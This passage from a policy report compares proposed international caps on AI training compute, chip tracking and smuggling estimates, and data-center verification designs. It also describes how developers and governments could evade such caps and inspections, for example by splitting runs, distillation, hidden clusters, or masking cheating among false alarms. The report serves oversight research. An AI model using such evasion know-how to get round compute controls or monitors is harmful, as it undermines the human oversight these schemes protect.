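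His regulators would have to recognize before training that a model will be strong in all three respects, which is the kind of prediction MIRI considers impossible. If they failed, his cap would allow a training run a thousand times larger than MIRI's limit. MIRI's lower cap is safer if there is little warning, but more restrictive than necessary if there is a lot.

The two caps would also affect different organizations. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 run costs around a million dollars, so its limit would restrict start-ups and well-funded universities as well as the largest companies. At the same price per operation, a 10^27 run would cost about a billion dollars, which only a few companies can pay. In 2025, the higher cap would not have required these companies to cancel any publicly known run. But Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for the lower cap, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922,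 which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

The largest training runs may already have reached Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about half that much compute, and outsiders can't say with confidence whether any closed model from 2026 exceeded the cap.

A high cap has the practical advantage that violations are easier to detect. MIRI concedes that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a run of 10^24 on 1,000, but it gave this little weight when choosing its limit. A low cap is even harder to enforce at large data centers. The New Carlisle site, with the computing power of 700,000 H100s, could in principle perform 10^24 FLOP in about an hour, whereas 10^27 would take about six weeks. Under the lower cap, inspectors would learn almost nothing from occasional visits to such a site and would have to monitor it continuously.

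### How developers could get around a cap

AI systems could become dangerous under a cap even if nobody hides chips or breaks the rules as written. Developers would look for improvements that don't count toward the limit, and each kind of improvement would leave different signs. Scher and colleagues propose that the authorities test models trained in the monitored band. If new models of a fixed size kept doing better on these tests, that would be a general sign that the cap was failing.

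A developer could keep improving a permitted model through more post-training. The sign would be an old model that scores far higher after a series of legal modifications. Scher and colleagues address this with the 10^23 limit, but as written it applies to each run, so ten runs of 9 × 10^22 could add up to 9 × 10^23 without any of them exceeding it. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later runs, because each is well inside the monitored band, but they couldn't do this for a long series of runs below 10^22. The book's draft has the same per-run wording.

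Aguirre's accounting adds all of these runs to the original model's total, so splitting them up doesn't avoid the cap. But his cap is so high that it hardly restricts post-training. The owner of a model the size of GPT-4 could use more than 40 times its original compute on further training before reaching 10^27. ControlAI's application license instead requires modified models to meet the safety rules again, particularly when their capabilities have increased.

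In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which can give the small model much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. This is a particular problem for MIRI's draft because dozens of models above the cap would remain in use and could be distilled. Warning signs would be a small model that performs almost as well as a much larger one, and training data that consists mainly of AI-written text. The draft's approved list of methods also covers how developers generate data. Inspectors would see the data for any run above 10^22 FLOP, but they would see nothing from smaller runs.

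Aguirre deals with distillation most directly, by counting the teacher model's compute toward the new model's total. Combined with MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, this rule would be extremely strict. DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so any new model that learned from its outputs would exceed the cap from the start. Negotiators who wanted both rules would need to exempt ordinary web data, which can contain such outputs, or they would outlaw almost all new training.

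*A Narrow Path* proposes a ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems, which could cover distillation. Its authors explained in an online discussion that the ban applies only to systems found by mathematical optimization, not to software that people write. A reader replied that nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT, is found by optimization. The ban would therefore easily cover distillation, but also a lot of harmless work.

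**Splitting a run across sites.** Ten unmonitored clusters of 16 H100s could together reach 10^24 FLOP in six months if splitting the run caused no loss of efficiency. In practice, the loss is large because the chips must constantly exchange data during training, and ordinary internet connections are slow. Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they work on a job together or have fast links between them, and they require a combined cluster above the limit to be in a monitored site. They also limit the total memory of an unmonitored cluster to make distributed training harder. The book's draft restricts research on distributed training methods. Signs of a split run would include linked buyers acquiring many small clusters and heavy, regular traffic between those clusters.

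In defense of Plan A, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that the largest successful decentralized training run has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. This is reassuring for a plan with a high limit, but less so for one with a low limit. If frontier scale means a run like Grok 4's, 0.1 percent is about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or half of MIRI's cap. The record for decentralized runs is therefore worth tracking, since such runs would approach a low cap much sooner than Aguirre's.

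**More compute at inference.** Developers can also let a finished model work longer on each problem, without changing its parameters. In early 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned that laws on frontier AI largely assumed that progress came from larger initial training runs, just as companies were turning to this kind of "reasoning" for further gains. The sign of such gains is an unchanged model that solves much harder problems when it gets more time or when many copies work together.

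Aguirre's is the only one of these plans with a numerical limit on inference. His speed cap of 10^20 FLOP per second covers a whole system of connected models, so developers can't avoid it by dividing the work among copies that cooperate. Independent copies would each have their own limit. A system running at the speed cap would perform 10^27 operations in about four months, so the cap on total compute could also apply to a very long chain of reasoning, even if the original model was small.

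Scher and colleagues set no limit on inference because they wanted to avoid more intrusive controls. As of August 2025, they thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough to advance AI research substantially just by running. They acknowledge that reasoning models are an early sign that this could change, and that their agreement would probably be sufficient only if governments adopted it soon. The timing matters more because the agreement exempts models finished before it begins, so a later start would leave people free to run more capable systems on large numbers of chips.

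## Finding the chips and gathering them in known sites

Inspectors can enforce a cap only on chips they know about, so the parties to an agreement have to find the world's AI chips and keep them where inspectors can go. The draft by Scher and colleagues and the AI Futures Project's Plan A propose similar steps. Governments would control new production at the factories, trace chips already sold, look for large data centers from outside, make owners declare what they have, and move the chips into monitored sites.

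The two designs differ in how small a chip owner they try to cover. Scher and colleagues would forbid unmonitored clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could find 98.5 percent of chips, and accepts that some will stay hidden.

### New production

New chips are the easiest to control because few firms can make them. Under Plan A, as Alexander describes it in Astral Codex Ten, the American and Chinese governments tell chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers. Both countries station auditors in the factories to check that new chips go to approved sites.

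Scher and colleagues would start earlier in the supply chain, with the plants that make logic dies and high-bandwidth memory, and then follow the parts through testing, packaging and assembly. A plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they could. Members could normally buy finished chips from one another, but they could buy chip-making equipment only if the United States and China both agreed, after considering whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement.

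Taiwan is an awkward case because TSMC makes most of the advanced logic dies there and China claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

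### Tracing the chips already sold

Factory inspections do not cover the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that already existed in May 2026. Scher and colleagues argue that governments should not ignore these chips, even though output is growing so fast that they will soon be a small share of the total. The danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, and a stock large enough to train a dangerous system stays large enough however many more chips are made.

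Sales records are the natural place to start, and outsiders can already roughly estimate how many chips have been sold. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's quarterly AI hardware revenue among chip models and uses estimated prices to calculate how many of each Nvidia shipped. It then compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the H100's generation, and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, through October 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) adds estimates of how many chips the largest American cloud companies, the developer xAI and Chinese customers own.

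Governments could demand customer records from Nvidia and TSMC, but these would only identify the buyer, who may have moved or resold the chips since. Inspectors would have to compare the records with a physical count. For example, according to press reports collected in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 gives investigators a reason to question Megaspeed, but it doesn't prove smuggling. Epoch's calculations allow for the possibility that none of these chips went to China.

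### Looking for data centers from outside

Large sites are hard to hide. The OpenAI data center in Abilene, Texas, is visible in commercial satellite images, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) puts its capacity at 0.6 gigawatts and half a million H100-equivalents, or about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The table applies this ratio to smaller clusters and shows how easily Scher and colleagues think governments could find them.

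| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 120 megawatts | Easy |
| 10,000 | 12 megawatts | Probably still easy |
| 1,000 | 1.2 megawatts | Unclear |
| 100 | 120 kilowatts | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 19 kilowatts | Difficult |

A cluster that draws nineteen kilowatts uses less power than one fast charger for electric cars. Satellites and electricity meters won't reveal it, so the authorities would need sales records, informants or a declaration from the owner.

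### Declaring the chips and moving them

Scher and colleagues describe two ways a national inventory can be incomplete. A government may fail to find chips inside its borders, or it may find them and conceal them from the other side. Its legal powers help with the first problem. It can require reporting, demand financial records from distributors, interview technicians who know how to build data centers, and send the police after suspected smugglers.

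Deliberate concealment is harder to deal with, because the government hiding the chips also runs the domestic search. Scher and colleagues propose that foreign inspectors accompany the national authorities, and that each side gather intelligence on the other's data centers before the agreement begins. Without that intelligence, neither side could tell whether the other's first declaration was honest.

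The draft gives each country 120 days to find its covered clusters, register them and bring them into declared facilities. The register lists the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Countries must update it at least every 90 days. An owner who wants to move chips must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors have watched someone destroy it, so that nobody can report working chips as broken and keep using them.

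Most large owners wouldn't have to move their chips. A data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where it is, in private hands, if inspectors could secure and monitor it. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into a manageable number of larger facilities. For comparison, the IAEA monitors over 700 nuclear facilities. Owners of the relocated chips would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

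The schedule is tight because receiving facilities may first need more power and floor space. Scher and colleagues consider a variant in which the largest sites must comply within ten days and those above 10,000 H100-equivalents within another thirty. This would let inspectors start with the easy cases, but it would give owners of smaller clusters more time to hide them.

Moving the chips might eventually become unnecessary. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes two ways to use hardware for verification, controlling its movement and modifying its design. A suitably modified chip could report its own location. Scher and colleagues expect secure versions of such mechanisms to need another two to five years of development. They think owners could then retrofit existing chips within one or two years, if governments had already tracked the chips. Until then, an owner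 whose chips the authorities can't find could decline to install the required software.

Plan A has the same final step. The two governments move the chips they have found into whitesites, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's data centers and install equipment that monitors the work.

### What the two numbers rest on

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is a compromise between what a small cluster can do and what inspectors can find. Training a new model at the prohibited scale on 16 chips would take years, as calculated in the previous section. The hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals owned that much. Scher and colleagues would have preferred a lower limit to leave some margin, and mention 8 as a possible later limit, but chose 16 partly because smaller clusters are even harder to find.

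The limit allows two standard servers with eight H100s each. A third in the same building would bring the owner under the agreement. Servers in different buildings also count together if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centers. Owners may not split up a cluster, or rotate chips among sites, to stay under the limit. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales of more than one H100-equivalent, but the draft doesn't require a register of every loose chip.

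The figure of 98.5 percent, by contrast, is a forecast of the result of a search that no government has tried. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives two reasons for it: most AI chips are in data centers that draw as much electricity as a power plant produces, and customer records should lead to the rest. The first reason is strong, because five American companies own most of the world's AI compute and their sites are publicly known. The estimate depends much more on the second, because the last few percent of chips are those with small owners or false records.

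A percentage can also be misleadingly reassuring. If the 1.5 percent refers to computing power, it was equal to 300,000 H100-equivalents of the world's stock in May 2026. One hidden project with that many chips could exceed MIRI's training cap of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. The same 1.5 percent could instead be spread over nearly 19,000 clusters of 16 chips.

MIRI's design has to reach much smaller owners than Plan A does, mainly because its agreement fails if anyone anywhere trains a system above a low, fixed cap, and it may have to prevent this for decades. A university department or a start-up with a thousand chips could break the cap in a month. Plan A is mainly meant to stop the two governments from getting ahead of each other while they raise a shared ceiling, and it is supposed to finish within a decade or two. A few thousand small owners have little effect on the balance between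 the governments, as long as the ceiling stays well above what those owners can train.

### What chip smuggling reveals about tracking

American export controls are a partial test of these hopes. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, but the chips kept arriving. According to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling by mid-2025 (CNAS 2025). One smuggler reportedly handled an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million.

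Epoch AI estimated total chip smuggling into China in April 2026. A smuggler has to divert a chip from the legal supply chain and then sell it in China, so Epoch made one estimate based on diversion and another based on sales.

To estimate diversion, Epoch added up the cases from 2024 and 2025 that prosecutors or journalists had alleged, which totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The missing Megaspeed chips and the servers that employees of the manufacturer Supermicro allegedly diverted made up about nine-tenths of that total. Epoch reduced the figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected cases. Its central assumption, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion, is that investigators detect a quarter of the trade. Epoch considers rates from 10 to 80 percent in its main text, but gives the upper limit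 as 60 percent in a note. Its median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch assumed there were between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Epoch also allowed for buyers who import chips without a dealer, and its median estimate was 700,000 chips.

Epoch combined the two methods and estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of the AI compute in China and 3 percent of the world's. The combined range is narrower than the range from either method alone because Epoch averaged the results of its simulations, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

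CNAS had earlier estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch's figure for the same year is 169,000 chips. The estimates differ more in computing power, at 103,000 H100-equivalents for CNAS and 159,000 for Epoch, because Epoch assumes that fewer of the chips were older models. The similar chip counts are weak confirmation, since Epoch took its assumptions about dealers in 2024 largely from CNAS.

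The estimates don't show that two cooperating governments would also miss most of these chips, because they describe a trade that Washington tries to stop and Beijing doesn't. Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so dealers can look for customers openly, and the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 of them. If China wanted to keep an agreement, its police could ask the same dealers who had bought the chips.

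The estimates are more worrying if China only pretends to cooperate. American sales records for a smuggled chip end with a front company in another country, so the United States would depend on China to say where the chip is now. If China declared 500,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, that could be all of them or less than a third, based on Epoch's range. American intelligence agencies may know more than the public does, but they would need to know much more to certify the declaration.

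Alexander says the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips were in whitesites. By Epoch's median estimate, China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so inspectors could miss no more than about 28,000. Even if they found every chip that China had made or imported legally, they would still have to find about 96 percent of the smuggled ones (92 and 97 percent at the two ends of Epoch's range). This may be possible with honest help from Chinese authorities, but no one has shown that they can track chips this closely from outside.

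The percentage could become easier to reach with time, because the AI Futures Project doesn't expect a deal before 2028 or 2029, and by then the chips smuggled through 2025 will be a much smaller part of China's stock. Those chips will still exist, though, and smugglers may have added more. Epoch's figures also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent, generally legally, in other countries. Inspectors should find those more easily, because the data centers that house them have records of them.

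### The surveillance objection

After Plan A appeared, several critics called this chip tracking an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replied that the rules are ordinary industrial regulation. Chip factories, buyers and data centers would register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips, and data centers that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs. Eventually, either government would be able to halt the chips.

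Alexander compares this with American rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies also register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can read. The rules irritate doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but a month's supply costs $14 and most people outside the business barely notice them. Alexander guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few percent and move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden.

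Some of this regulation already exists. Alexander notes that in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to identify their customers and their customers' customers, and to certify the physical security of the sites, as part of a policy of selling certain chips to China. Few critics of Plan A seem to have objected to these requirements.

Alexander concedes that Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If production of phones and computers grew to about twice today's level, the plan might also tax them for a time or require makers to redesign them. He sees no need to license them now, because training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, and nobody could gather that many in secret.

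The comparison with Xanax is convincing for factories and large buyers, although pharmacies don't have to admit inspectors from a rival power. It is less convincing for MIRI's limit, because the authorities would need informants and searches to find two or three servers in an office. Alexander himself says that drug bans led to police raids and smuggling gangs, and a lower limit would make enforcement more like those bans.

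Falling prices would make this worse. Alexander estimates that the price of a given amount of chip performance falls 30 percent a year. At that rate, the $500,000 of hardware at MIRI's limit would cost about $84,000 after five years and $14,000 after ten. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten said they would already buy AI chips for home use if they were affordable. Ordinary people are unaffected by the rule today mainly because of the price. Enforcing an agreement for decades might mean policing many private owners, unless its other controls kept chips expensive.

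Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse centralized chips and monitored training runs. They answer that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement, one to ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. They would limit the danger through narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. This answer will satisfy only readers who already think superintelligence is likely soon. It also leaves a problem with consolidation itself, since a government that can shut down a data center to stop a dangerous project can also shut down one used by a company it dislikes.

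In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critic of the AI Futures Project worries less about registering chips than about what governments could read once the chips were in whitesites. Inspectors' equipment would provide physical access to people's exchanges with AI, at a time when most business and politics might depend on AI. Under Plan A, some services are guaranteed to keep no record of what users ask, but by the critic's account the full guarantee covers only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while up to 100 billion have no guarantee. Nothing in the deal would make either government honor the guarantee.

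A member of the AI Futures Project replied that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, where fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about it. He added that Plan A would still work with far more private use and without the ban on open-weight models. If so, Plan A could include stronger privacy rules with little loss of safety. But another commenter doubted that governments would keep any rule that limited their own power. Plan A's main protection against this is competition. Alexander reports that Plan A forecasts about ten strong AI companies in three to six countries by 2035. A user who distrusted one company could switch to another, though all would run their models in monitored data centers.

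## Checking what the chips are used for

Even if inspectors know where the chips are, they can't tell from outside whether a server is answering customers or training a new model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, splits verification into four tasks. One is to make sure no data centers are hidden. The other three apply to known data centers, where inspectors have to confirm that the chips did the work their owner declared, that they did no other work, and that the declared work is allowed.

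An owner could evade inspectors who made only some of these checks. It could report truthfully on 90% of its chips' time and omit the rest, or account for every hour but label a training run as chatbot traffic. Even an honestly declared model could exceed the agreed limit on abilities without anyone noticing, if nobody tested it properly.

### What each plan needs to know

Inspectors need the least information to enforce a plan that only bans large training runs. They have to distinguish training from inference and estimate the size of any training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a fairly simple way to do this. Chips used for training constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a chatbot's answers contain very little. Inspectors could allow fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips and only a slow link to the outside. The group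 could still serve text to customers but couldn't efficiently join a larger training run, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code.

The limit works better with a high cap than with a low one. At 40 percent utilization, 128 H100s could reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP by themselves in about seven and a half months. Better methods for training over slow connections would also weaken the limit.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires more than this, because inspectors have to read the code to enforce its list of approved methods. Aguirre's accounting would also require a record of where the training data came from.

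Plan A requires the most information about how chips are used. Its ceiling applies to capabilities, so inspectors must establish which model is running and whether it is the one that passed the agreed tests, since a more capable model could look the same from outside. Plans B, C and D have no foreign inspectors, so governments need this information only as far as they want to check their own companies.

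Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, thinks that total FLOP and the split between training and inference reveal too little. His paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) lists rules that governments might want, such as running only approved models and banning their use for fraud or covert influence campaigns. He wants evidence that identifies every forward pass, meaning each time a model processes an input. The hardest violation to catch is using an approved model for a banned purpose. He expects a system that can catch this to also catch unapproved models and secret training.

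### MIRI's design for mutual inspection

Cankaya wants to add monitoring to existing data centers using parts already on the market. He assumes that two hostile governments take part, and that one may want to cheat while the other wants to steal its secrets. The United States and China, for example, would check each other's data centers in the same way. The AI servers in each data center would sit in closed groups, and each group's only connection to the outside would pass through a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable.

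1. The tap turns each batch of traffic into a hash, a short code calculated from the data. Changing the data changes the hash, but nobody can work out the data from the hash.
2. The hashes go to both governments, while the traffic itself stays in China. China also writes a manifest that lists which traffic belongs to which job. It can't alter the traffic records later, because they would no longer match the hashes.
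3. The United States picks some of the hashes at random, possibly months afterwards.
4. China feeds the matching records, with the model and its settings, into an isolated set of computers in the same data center. These computers check the records against the hashes, repeat the calculation and compare the result with the recorded output.
5. Software on the same computers checks whether the job was inference, whether the model was on the approved list and whether the use was allowed.
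6. If the computers agree, they release a short verdict to both sides. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

The isolated computers form at least three separate clusters, one trusted by China, one by the United States and one by a third party. Cankaya chose this arrangement because nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and never got beyond extremely simple chips. In his design, the only equipment that both sides must trust contains no digital logic. It includes glass splitters that copy a light signal and one-way data links. When an American device sends a message, China receives a copy and can check that the message contains only what the two sides agreed on.

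Repeating a large model's work takes powerful AI chips, which neither side can fully trust. A small, simple computer therefore sends one of these chips the inputs but not the output that China recorded. Without that output to copy, the chip has to do the calculation to produce a match.

Even two honest runs can give slightly different results, because chips round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. A cheat could hide information in these differences or use them to excuse a mismatch. Cankaya proposes that the owner record what affects the rounding: the type of chip, the exact parameters, the software, how the work was divided among chips and how many requests they processed together. Only the last of these changes during normal inference.

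A tap on the outer connection records what enters and leaves, but not what happens inside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies such a tap for a whole data center and acknowledges that it doesn't directly prevent secret computation. The tap is meant to keep the results from getting out. That would obstruct a company that wanted to sell a secret model, but it does less for MIRI's goal of preventing the training itself.

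Memory checks can cover part of this gap. Inspectors fill the servers' memory with random data and then ask for random pieces of it under a time limit. If the servers return the correct data in time, there was no room left for an undeclared model, and the random data has overwritten anything stored there before. Filling the working memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes and filling their solid-state drives takes hours, so inspectors would do this only occasionally. They could also compare the declared work with the amount the chips could have done.

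Physical security is also necessary, because the owner could otherwise add a connection that bypasses the tap. Cameras, sensors or guards record who enters the data center and which machines they touch, and inspectors examine randomly chosen components.

Training is harder to check than inference. A closed group for inference can be as small as a few hundred chips, but a training run may need a boundary around the entire cluster, or taps on internal links that carry far more data. This is a bigger problem for Plan A, which lets companies continue to train models below its ceiling. At a site where all training is banned, inspectors only have to confirm that the chips are running nothing but inference.

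### How many checks are enough

Inspectors don't have to repeat most of the work. If a fraction p of the records is false and they check n records at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 300 checks find nothing wrong, inspectors can be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the records are false. After 3,000 clean checks, that limit falls to 0.1 percent. The number of checks needed to rule out a given percentage doesn't depend on the size of the data center.

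Larger sites need more checks to rule out the same amount of hidden computing. Suppose an owner hides a run of 10^24 FLOP among the declared work of 100,000 H100s. The run uses as much computing as the whole site does in seven hours, whether the owner does it all at once or spreads it over a year. If inspectors sample evenly across all the computing and recognize the run whenever they hit it, eleven checks a day for a year give them about a 96 percent chance of catching it. A site with 700,000 H100s would need seven times as many checks, or 77 a day, which is still very few.

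This makes sampling seem well suited to enforcing a training cap, but the checks happen afterwards. An owner who used the whole site would finish the run in seven hours, probably before anyone examined the records. Sampling can't stop a government that no longer cares about getting caught, but it can deter one that does, which is the kind of cheat Cankaya has in mind.

Sampling is also much weaker against rare misuse. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day. If inspectors found no violations in about 11,000 checks, they could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the requests broke the rules. But that could still be nearly 5 million requests, more than enough for a fraud campaign. To prevent particular uses of AI, however rare, a plan would have to screen far more of the traffic or rely on the developer's own safeguards.

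Cankaya based his figure of 11,000 checks a day on a different method, zero-knowledge proofs, which he would prefer to the isolated computers if they become practical. These proofs show mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the data, so no American device would handle Chinese secrets. In one experiment, a single A100 took 803 seconds to produce a proof for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, about 100 chips could produce 11,000 proofs a day. Cankaya expects models a hundred times larger to need about ten times as many chips. However, nobody has yet worked out how to reproduce an AI chip's exact rounding inside such a proof.

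### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues would combine network taps with five other methods. They call the six methods layers and argue that a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself. The table summarizes their assessment.

| Layer | How it works | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their own activity | Shows the most about what a chip does | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
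| Network taps | Devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Can work with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware near the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether declared work adds up to the total | Can work with existing chips | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations in confidence | Simple and ready to use | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
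| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Each government spies on the other | A government can do it alone | Adversarial, and hard for others to confirm |

Cankaya's design belongs mostly to the second layer. Its taps are simpler than some that Baker and colleagues consider, because they only record traffic at the edge of a group of servers, and the isolated computers analyze it.

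On-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Some chips already include versions of them for ordinary cybersecurity, such as a check that only approved software starts up. But a government would have to trust a report from a chip that its rival may have designed, made or tampered with. A signed report is useless if someone has extracted the chip's secret signing key. Cankaya therefore advises researchers to give up on making complex chips that both governments can trust.

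An intermediate option is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it communicates with. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this approach flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). Owners could add one version to existing chips, but each government would still have to satisfy itself that the processor was secure.

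The layers are probably less independent than they seem. Whistleblowing and interviews both depend on employees, and a government that chose a small, loyal team for a secret project would weaken both. The technical layers depend on physical access to the same buildings. Several layers still help, because a cheat would have to defeat all of them every time.

Baker and colleagues' proposals cover thousands of advanced chips running for several months. A thousand chips can exceed MIRI's cap in a month, so verification built for large-scale AI could fail to detect a violation of the strictest agreement.

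### What exists so far

Some parts are closer to ready than others. Network taps are ordinary commercial products, and the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its trading traffic. Taps that are secure against a hostile government don't exist yet. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Cankaya has shown that exact replay is possible on Qwen3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, but he didn't optimize the software for speed. As far as he knows, nobody has yet shown that a timing test over the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

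Two companies are now testing combinations of these parts. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes its pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot uses network taps and repeated calculations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It compares outputs statistically, so the two runs don't have to match exactly. Amodo is also working on memory checks and power analysis. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures.

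Lucid's arrangement is especially valuable because the people who built the equipment don't decide how to test it. But both projects are tiny compared with a data center like New Carlisle. At that scale, faults that are rare in a small project happen daily, and owners have many more cables and people to watch. Neither project shows that the method would withstand attacks by a government that could practice on a copy of the equipment.

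Estimates of how long the rest will take vary. A news summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), gives one to two years for developing Plan A's verification technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years, but that most other methods needed years of research. The University of Oxford's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes verification in data centers as possible within a few years, with serious effort and purpose-built hardware. Cankaya avoids purpose-built chips because he wants installation to take weeks or months once the design is ready.

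One to two years seems plausible for checking inference at a few cooperative sites, but optimistic for checking training runs across large clusters, where engineers still don't know whether taps will work at the necessary speeds. The estimates also assume funding. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants the US government's AI testing center to lead a consortium with industry to build and deploy prototypes.

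Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept the system only if it costs less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. At New Carlisle, where total capital costs are $35 billion, these limits would be at most $3.5 billion and $350 million. Equipping the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the same price per chip would cost up to about $10 billion at the 1 percent limit. These amounts are targets, and nobody has built enough of the system to know whether it can meet them.

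Governments could start checking how chips are used before the verification technology is ready if they accepted more intrusive inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access to data centers can often substitute for devices that are still unavailable. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programs and interviews to provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. An early agreement would therefore rely mainly on people, such as inspectors and whistleblowers, and each side would have to reveal more to its rival.

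### Whether verification can work without trust

Supporters of Plan A describe its verification as "trustless". Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, calls this a category error. He argues that governments would still have to trust the first declaration of chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the rules for classifying work, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. They would also have to trust each other not to use inspections for spying.

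Cankaya's design is strongest on hardware, since each side relies on its own computers and checks everything the other side's devices send out. It can't show that the first declaration is complete, because random sampling covers only the data centers on the list. The design still needs people to guard the equipment. Cankaya suggests mixed teams whose members watch one another, which makes bribery or coercion harder but doesn't rule them out.

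The most difficult problem is interpreting the evidence. A mismatch between a record and its hash could mean cheating, a software error or a stray particle that flipped a bit in memory. If one in every 10,000 checks produced a false alarm, a site that follows the rules and runs 3,000 checks a day would raise an alarm about every three days. The agreement would soon collapse if the United States treated each alarm as a violation, but China could hide cheating among the alarms if the United States dismissed them all as faults.

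Long testing before the agreement would establish how many faults to expect, so a sudden rise would be suspicious. Cankaya also wants both sides to agree in advance on a series of increasingly detailed investigations that end in a finding of error or malice, but he hasn't designed them. Other questions are harder to settle by procedure. Software can check whether a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether a new model belongs there, or whether a request counts as a banned use, takes judgment. The two governments may disagree for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

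Friedman is therefore right that the system as a whole isn't trustless. The word fits a narrower part of it, checking whether a sampled record is genuine, and progress there is still useful because it leaves the governments less to argue about. Plan A requires more judgment than a training cap does, since its inspectors have to measure capabilities as well as count operations. Friedman supports research on verification and limited access to declared civilian data centers. He objects mainly to the speed and scale of Plan A, which he says goes from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. By his account, the AI Futures Project concedes in its own assessment that core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule.

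### The risk to secrets

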